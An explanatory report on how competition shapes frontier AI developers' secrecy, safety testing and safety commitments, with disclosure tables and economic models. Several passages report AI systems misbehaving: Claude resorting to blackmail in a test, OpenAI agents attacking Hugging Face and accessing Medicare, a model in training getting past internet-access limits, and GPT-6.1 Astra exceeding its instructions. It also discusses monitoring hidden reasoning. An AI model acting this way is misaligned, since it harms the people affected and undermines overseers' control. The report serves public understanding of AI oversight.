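Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to data from the corporate card provider Ramp, cited by Axios. This shows that a leader can lose its place, but not that its customers left. A challenger with 50 customers can overtake a leader with 100 by winning 150 of the next 200 new customers, which puts it ahead by 200 to 150 even if the leader keeps all its customers.

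Data from Vercel, a platform for software developers, is more informative because it covers both use and spending. Open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers probably used cheap models for simple work and paid for Claude on harder tasks. Programmers can change models easily on such a platform, so customers elsewhere may be slower to switch.

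Developers have behaved as though their customers could leave. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, so it could not rely for long on customers' attachment to an older model. Switching costs therefore do little to protect a developer that wants to delay a release.

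Consumers may be more attached. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. These users valued the way GPT-4o responded, which they could not have taken to a rival by exporting their conversations. Their attachment gave them a reason to stay with OpenAI, but also made it harder for the company to retire a model with known faults.

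Developers can more easily keep prices low and keep overtaking one another while many people are still choosing their first AI service. Once growth slows, a new developer has to win most of its customers from competitors, and Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to make that difficult. Established developers would then gain less from attracting new customers with low prices and more from charging existing customers higher prices.

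## What developers keep secret and why

Customers can leave a careless developer only if they learn that it was careless. They can judge a chatbot's answers themselves, but they mostly depend on the developer to tell them how it trained the model, which tests went badly and what accidents it has had. The developer may stay quiet because rivals could use the information to catch up or to win over worried customers. It may also fear that attackers would use the information or that someone would sue.

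| Information withheld | Competitive reason | Security reason | Legal reason | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and compute | Rivals could copy the methods | Others could build dangerous models sooner | Contracts with suppliers may forbid disclosure | Researchers, and towns that supply the power and water |
| Training data | Good data is expensive to find | Attackers could plant harmful text in known sources | Copyright owners could sue | Authors, and people whose personal data the developer used |
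| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out an answer) | Rivals could train on them | They may contain dangerous details | Harmful or private text could lead to lawsuits | Users who want to check an answer |
| Unreleased models in internal use | Rivals would learn how far ahead the developer is | Thieves would know what to steal | Shareholders could sue over plans that fall through | Anyone the models harm before release |
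| Safety findings | Rivals could copy a fix or advertise a flaw | Attackers could exploit a flaw | Plaintiffs could use them as evidence | Users of other developers' models |
| Incidents | Customers could move to a rival | Attackers could repeat them | Victims could sue and regulators could investigate | Victims, who cannot limit the damage |

Most secrets could be kept for several reasons, and the developer chooses which to give. Security sounds like a more responsible reason than competition, so when a developer cites security, it is worth asking whether a less detailed disclosure would help an attacker. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that eight of the 13 companies they assessed described how they protect their models from theft, and judged that these disclosures did little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google were among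 the eight, although both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

### From GPT-4 to hidden reasoning

In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4's abilities, publishing many of its test results.

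In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but showed users only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring among the reasons for hiding the full reasoning. The company hoped to monitor it for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if OpenAI did not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and the company did not want users to see reasoning that might break them.

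The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to look acceptable, but it doesn't strictly require hiding that reasoning. A company could show the raw text with a warning, but it would then be tempted by every embarrassing passage to clean up the reasoning through training, which would make monitoring less useful. Hiding the text removes that temptation, but it also means that only the company can monitor the reasoning.

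The competitive reason for hiding a model's reasoning became clearer in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose reasoning users could read. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with R1. One of these models, small enough to run on a good home computer, solved 55.5% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high school students. GPT-4o solved 9.3%. A rival with access to o1's raw reasoning might have made similar gains without paying for the original research.

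### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can also learn from a model's ordinary answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute, because neither company had published its training data or evidence in full.

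A developer can try to stop others from copying its model by closing suspicious accounts, limiting use or hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic went further with a policy, since abandoned, of secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers. Konwinski reports that researchers objected to the company changing Claude's behaviour without telling users. A safety researcher may send a model thousands of systematic questions, much as a copier would. If the model's answers were secretly made worse, she could unknowingly publish false conclusions about its safety.

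Preventing copying can also protect the public, since a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But a developer that mainly wanted to protect the public could still give approved researchers reliable access. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed, five, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offered special access and roughly how many people had it.

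### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their leading model. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third edition in December 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still discussing that edition in October 2026.

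Of the 100 points, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about problems. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the information, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

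| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

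The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the change. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made several others stricter. Four low-scoring companies also joined the group. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell only from 55 to 49, and Meta and Mistral account for most of the points lost.

Some companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the company. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier.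 Anthropic was one of the companies that stopped writing one.

Companies disclose least about what goes into their models. On average, they earned 15% of the points for describing their data and 26% for compute, compared with 69% for information about the release. Scores for data and compute were already low in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which gave ten developers an average of 20% for data and 17% for compute.

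Wan and colleagues suggest that developers withhold information about data for legal reasons and about compute for competitive ones. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and other authors could use a full list of a developer's sources to check whether they had a claim. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Compute is expensive and scarce, so developers may see their use of it as an advantage worth hiding. This secrecy also leaves the public without basic facts about energy and water use. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models.

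Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM spent about $10 million on its model and Writer $7-8 million, while a frontier model can cost billions. A rival gains much less from learning how to build a $10 million model. Wan and colleagues also note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most, which fits better with the explanation that companies keep secrets to protect themselves from competitors.

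The scores measure only what a company discloses about one public model. A company could score well with a dangerous model if it documented that model thoroughly, and keeping a much stronger model secret would not lower its score.

### Why silence costs so little

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 why companies might disclose even mediocre results. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers will pay $1 for each point they expect. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would expect 50 points and pay $50. Developers scoring above 50 would then reveal their scores so they could charge more. Buyers would now expect only 25 points from a silent developer, so those scoring above 25 would disclose too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to disclose, and buyers take silence as a sign of a bad score.

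The argument assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers can check it and that they care about what it reveals. Later economists, among them Robert Verrecchia, added a cost of disclosure, such as the value of what rivals learn. Let c be that cost and b the amount buyers pay for each point of safety. If developers below a score of T stay silent, buyers expect T ÷ 2 from a silent one. A developer with exactly T points earns the same either way, so bT − c = bT ÷ 2, which gives

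T = 2c ÷ b

- Disclosure costs $3 and buyers pay $1 a point: T = 6, so almost every developer discloses.
- Disclosure costs $30 and buyers pay $1 a point: T = 60, so most stay silent.
- Disclosure costs $3 and buyers pay 10 cents a point: T = 60 again.
- Disclosure costs $30 and buyers pay 10 cents a point: T = 600, which is above the highest possible score, so nobody discloses.

Frontier AI is probably closest to the last case, because disclosure can help rivals catch up and buyers pay little for protection against disasters that would mostly harm other people. In the second and third cases, a silent developer could have a score of 59 or 0, so buyers can't conclude much from its silence.

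Buyers also struggle to check what developers tell them. If a developer with a score of 20 can claim 90 without anyone noticing, an honest developer gains nothing by announcing a real 90. Only two of the 13 companies published the code and questions needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

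The transparency scores fit the theory fairly well. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that focus on consumers. Business customers take on more of a model's risks when they build products on it, and they have staff who can read the documents. But thirteen companies are too few to prove the point, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling to businesses. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, and good results on those tests attract customers. Only four published tests of their models' risks at release, which could help someone sue them.

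Openness can damage a company's reputation more than silence. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test, and that under certain instructions it might lock wrongdoers out of their systems or email the authorities. Many news articles criticised Claude for this behaviour. Anthropic later gave other developers' models a similar test and found blackmail among them too. Readers who had seen only the first headlines could have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous, when Anthropic had only been the first to report the problem.

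Professional raters may take silence more seriously. The Future of Life Institute, an American think-tank, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, including how much information they share. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, and no company earned an A in any category in July 2026. Not answering did the four companies no obvious harm. xAI's owner, SpaceX, completed a record share offering the month before, although investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business.

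Developers can become more open when outside pressure grows. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. But in late 2026 Tencent published an 81-page system card that included independent tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and to pressure at home, where officials were planning a new AI law. Both kinds of pressure can work even if buyers don't notice which developers disclose nothing.

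### Delayed and unpublished research

Developers also hold back research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing papers that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. An embargo that long could delay a paper about a flaw in a current model until most customers had moved to its successor.

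Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. OpenAI may have had reasons other than hiding it from rivals. Writing a paper takes weeks, many results are minor, and some would show attackers how to get around a safeguard. But some safety research also makes models more useful. For example, a better way to supervise a model on difficult tasks can improve both its work and its honesty, so publishing the method would help rivals improve both in their own models.

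Evidence of competitive secrecy about safety is clearer in the self-driving car industry. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) investigated why companies seldom share crash data and found that they treat knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. AI developers could have the same reason for secrecy where customers pay for reliability. If three developers each spent a year finding the same way to stop a model from deleting files, two of those years would be wasted, and customers of the last developer to find it would live with the fault longest.

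### What staff may say

Employees know much of what a developer leaves out of its reports. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal trade secrets, which any company has a fair reason to protect. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets.

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, so former employees also needed the company's cooperation to sell their shares. Someone with $1 million of shares risked losing all of them by publicly criticizing the company even once.

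After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. It dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Even without such a clause, employees may have financial reasons to stay quiet. An employee who owns shares loses money if her criticism lowers their price, and one who hopes to work for another developer may not want a reputation for speaking out. Whistleblower protection laws, discussed later, cover only some of these losses.

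### Models that only the company uses

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Thorbecke mentions reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Outsiders have little other information about such models because system cards usually appear at release, so a company can use a model for months before the public learns about its risks.

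Internal work also makes up a large part of what developers do and uses most of Anthropic's compute. If a strong model speeds up research, the developer gains by using it early and keeping rivals unsure of the size of its lead. Silence could also make the race safer, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, but not if rivals overestimated the lead and hurried anyway.

A developer can reveal that a model exists without letting everyone use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations, because the model was very good at finding security weaknesses. Disclosing the model told the public about the danger, and restricting access allowed time to fix the weaknesses before many attackers had a similar tool.

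### How long incidents stay hidden

Models can harm outsiders before release. At least three of the four 2026 incidents in the table happened during tests or training, when no customer was using the model. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates of the incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure, and Press Trust of India reported the September incident.

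| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September (Australian government) |
| Attack on Hugging Face by AI agents (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Break-ins at three organisations during faulty tests (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
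| Agent in training got past limits on its internet access (OpenAI) | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

The Australian government learned of the access to Medicare 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the access for at least the first 44 of those days. It found out in August and told the government 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out.

Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins at least 91 days after the first.

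Slow detection was therefore as serious a problem as secrecy. The two are connected, because a developer that expects an incident to bring lawsuits and lost customers has less reason to pay for monitoring that could uncover one. Stricter reporting duties could weaken that incentive further if they applied only to incidents the developer already knew about.

OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days and paused much of the work on its most capable models. By then a US senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so the company had more to lose by waiting. One quick disclosure doesn't establish a trend, and the table can include only incidents that became public.

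### When secrecy protects people

Some information is dangerous to publish. Instructions for repeating an attack are useful to criminals until the victim has fixed the weakness, and a detailed training recipe could help a less careful company build a similar model. Even a safety test can be risky to publish in full, since developers could train their models to pass it without making them safer.

Konwinski replies that secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. He points out that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because people could openly challenge one another's assumptions. But that kind of openness can coexist with some secrets. For example, an airline accident report can explain why a plane crashed without publishing the airline's computer passwords.

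Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) suggest in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that disclosure should start with who needs the information and what they would use it to decide. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it, so both have a professional interest in the subject. Their example is Anthropic's September 2026 report on people who misused Claude, which includes a case of domestic surveillance covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such reports help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. They also show Anthropic catching wrongdoers, so they are easier to publish than an account of its own mistakes.

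Developers can give different audiences different amounts of detail. The victim of an incident needs to know at once which systems to secure. A regulator may need the developer's logs, and rivals that want to pause together may need evidence of one another's training. The public often needs only the date, the consequences and the developer's response, none of which would help an attacker much. OpenAI may have needed some of the time before 10 September to establish what had happened at Medicare, but a private warning to the Australian government in August would have revealed nothing to criminals or competitors.

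## Testing time and safety commitments under competition

OpenAI was slow to warn the Australian government about harm that had already happened. Developers also have to decide how long to test each model for potential harm before release, and competition gives them a reason to stop early. Safety commitments are supposed to counter this pressure, but several developers have written theirs to allow weaker safeguards if a rival is less careful.

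### How a release decision is made

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows the usual steps, starting with tests of what the model could do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early hacking tests that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the higher of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After further tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

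That decision required the company to have stronger protections in place both during development and after release. Under the framework, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the protections and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Astra reached its first customers that month.

A rival's launch can lead a developer to cut tests short, treat an unclear result as a pass, accept weaker protections or set a launch date before it has the results.

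Safety tests often give unclear results. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it added protections anyway, but a company in more of a hurry could use the same results to justify a launch.

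Competition can also shorten tests without anyone deciding to be careless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that appears once in every 1,000 tasks. Testers run 700 tasks a week, so they have about a 50% chance each week of finding the flaw if it exists. If they miss it, the developer will lose 80 units after release, so its expected loss without any tests is 8 units.

- First week of tests: the expected loss falls from 8 to 4, a gain of 4
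- Second week: it falls from 4 to 2, a gain of 2
- Third week: it falls from 2 to 1, a gain of 1
- Fourth week: it falls from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5

If the developer loses 0.75 for each week of delay, it will test for three weeks. If a rival launches a better model and the loss rises to 2.5 a week, it will test for only one week, and the chance of missing an existing flaw will rise from about 12% to 50%. These figures count only the developer's own losses, so three weeks may already be too short once losses to others are included.

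Automation can make up for some of the lost time. Software that ran 2,100 tasks in a day would find as much as the testers found in three weeks. But automation cannot speed up a trial in which people do laboratory work, and it mostly finds the kinds of flaws that someone thought to test for.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference and gave safety staff nine days to test it. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May, the day before the conference. According to the newspaper's sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded the company's limit for persuasion. OpenAI stood by the release and rated the model a medium risk, a level at which its rules allowed release.

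The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One former GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that its use of automation struck "a good balance", according to The Decoder. The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because that model was a much bigger step forward than most later ones. Still, a test of a few days would miss the kind of dangerous abilities that took two months to find.

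Developers have also been late to report their results. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after announcing the model. In 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and xAI made Grok 4 available about six weeks before publishing one. OpenAI and Google decided for themselves when their promises to report applied. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model, and Google had described its early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental.

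By late 2026, the leading American developers normally tested their models before release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote that skipping these tests would be "insane", and that skipping tests by outsiders now would be too. He objected that a bad result does not oblige a company to do anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two weeks earlier on 18 November, described a stricter procedure in which a model needs a safety review before it can advance to each new stage. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

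Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, as well as system cards. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than its public models, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. This partly closes the gap left by system cards that appear only at release.

Anthropic must also ask outsiders to review a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days, and their comments can come after it has made its decision. It has set no minimum time for testing a model.

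### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as PC Gamer recalled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had always reserved the right to loosen its rules if less careful rivals reached the same capabilities, but its normal rule was to stop regardless of what rivals did.

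Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It publishes its own safety goals and grades its progress toward them, but does not treat the goals as "hard commitments".

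Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

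Neither rule applies to a close race with one careless competitor, although this is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Such a race is also the most likely case, because leads have been short. Uncertainty weakens the promise further, because Anthropic has to delay only when it is confident about its rivals.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This fits Gan's result that restraint by one developer achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic also says it could not meet some future requirements alone. It cites the research institute RAND, which considers meeting the strongest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible" and thinks developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

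These are good reasons not to make a promise that the company expects to break. Anthropic says it could have defined the future requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, and it is better to admit the problem than to hide it that way. But the company had met the existing requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before keeping it became very difficult, so nobody learned whether the company would have stopped.

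### When a rival's conduct lowers the standard

OpenAI had given itself a similar way out ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

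Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas its earlier limit had been medium risk. The difference is smaller than that comparison suggests, because the earlier limit applied to the risk left after protections. OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its protections had reduced the risk to medium or below.

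The requirement to be more protective than the rival sets a low minimum when the rival's protections are weak. If OpenAI's protections stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 41% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk is therefore more important, but a careless rival makes that condition easier to satisfy too.

Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and a careless developer raises it to 5% by releasing a poorly protected model. A second such release might raise the chance only to 5.5%, because attackers already have what they need. The second developer can truthfully say that its release added little, although it would have added 4 percentage points if it had come first. If four more developers made the same argument and each added another 0.5 points, the chance would reach 7.5%.

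Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model is safe enough. If marginal risk plays a major role in their decision, the board and the trust that elects most of its directors must approve the decision, and the company must explain how its risks compare with its competitors'. OpenAI has to announce any adjustment it makes, so outsiders would at least know it had used its clause.

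Rivals' conduct could also affect the standards that Google and Meta apply. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google wrote that its use of the protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework applies to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta can argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it.

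| Policy | What triggers action | Who decides | What a rival's conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model reaches a set danger level without the required safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic could loosen its rules if a less careful rival reached the same level |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The company judges the risk in regular reports | The same two, plus the board and trust if marginal risk is a major reason | Whether Anthropic has promised to delay at all |
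| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" danger requires protections before release; "Critical" requires them during development too | OpenAI's leaders, after advice from safety staff | OpenAI may adjust its requirements under the four conditions |
| Google, 2025 | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Google's internal safety councils | Google may make its protections depend on what others adopt |
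| Meta, 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk, so it stops development | Meta's senior managers | A similar model elsewhere may mean that Meta's is not unique |

Companies outside this table have made weaker promises. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the 12 policies companies had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development, but only six included both. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, even though a model can cause harm before release. The comparison covers Anthropic's earlier policy, not version 3.0.

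OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had found that the existing version did not fully address the dangers of training and testing its most capable models.

### Whether developers keep their promises

Twenty companies have promised to publish a safety policy, 16 of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but METR found only 12 policies a year and a half later. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a policy, but most other promises are harder to verify because the evidence is inside the company.

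In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined eight promises that 16 companies had made to the American government, beginning in 2023. These included letting outsiders test models and protecting models from theft. The researchers used a detailed checklist to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protection from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

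The low scores show that outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept their promises to guard against theft, so a company that ignores such a promise runs little risk of losing customers over it. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because it might have excellent security and disclose nothing about it.

The Future of Life Institute's grades, mentioned earlier, measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. A company could keep every promise and still receive a poor grade because it had promised very little.

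In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for this work. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said the team had struggled to get enough compute. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never provided the promised share.

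The wording of OpenAI's promise to give its safety team compute would have made it hard to enforce even if someone had tried. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it owed the team 20 by mid-2027, an average of 5 a year. It could have provided almost nothing at first and claimed that the rest would come later. The phrase "to date" also fixed the promised amount, so it would become a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI bought more. With a yearly minimum and an outside auditor, the shortfall would have come to light much sooner.

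California requires large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for legal duties. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for these duties and its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. This separation probably makes the more ambitious promises easier to revise.

### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

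Developers can also be more careful than their promises require. Several paused training or withheld models in 2026, and some of these decisions were probably expensive.

| Decision | Did an incident force it? | Cost to the developer | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release | No; the model was very good at hacking | Much of a lead of several months, by its own account | February to June |
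| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Partly; the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | "Great cost and delays" from its security work, with no figure | Two weeks |
| Anthropic paused some riskier training environments | It followed break-ins during tests | No figure | Several weeks |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | Yes; a model in training got past limits on its internet access | Lost ground to competitors, by its own account | 11 days |
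| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No outside incident; the model did not reliably stay within its instructions in tests | Sales from a launch planned for October | Past the planned launch |
| Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model | No, by its own account | At least six weeks of progress | November to at least January |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. Monitoring is a cost that continues after the pause. It now takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so the company would spend $200 million to monitor $1 billion of such work. Rivals that did less monitoring could spend that money on stronger models. But some of OpenAI's monitoring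 filled an earlier gap, because nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The halt in September lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This should make later pauses faster, though someone still has to decide to give the order. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company said on 30 November that it had accepted competitive losses to make the pause. It cited the pause in arguing for shared limits, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

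OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause after an attack. After an attack, a company has to prevent a repeat and satisfy investigators, so pausing may be in its own interest. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, when the public had seen no harm from the model. It also had a commercial reason for caution, since customers would not want an agent that exceeded its instructions.

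Meta's restraint is harder to assess. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was also resisting calls for an industry-wide slowdown, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies could restrain themselves.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He said the company wanted time to protect the model better from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

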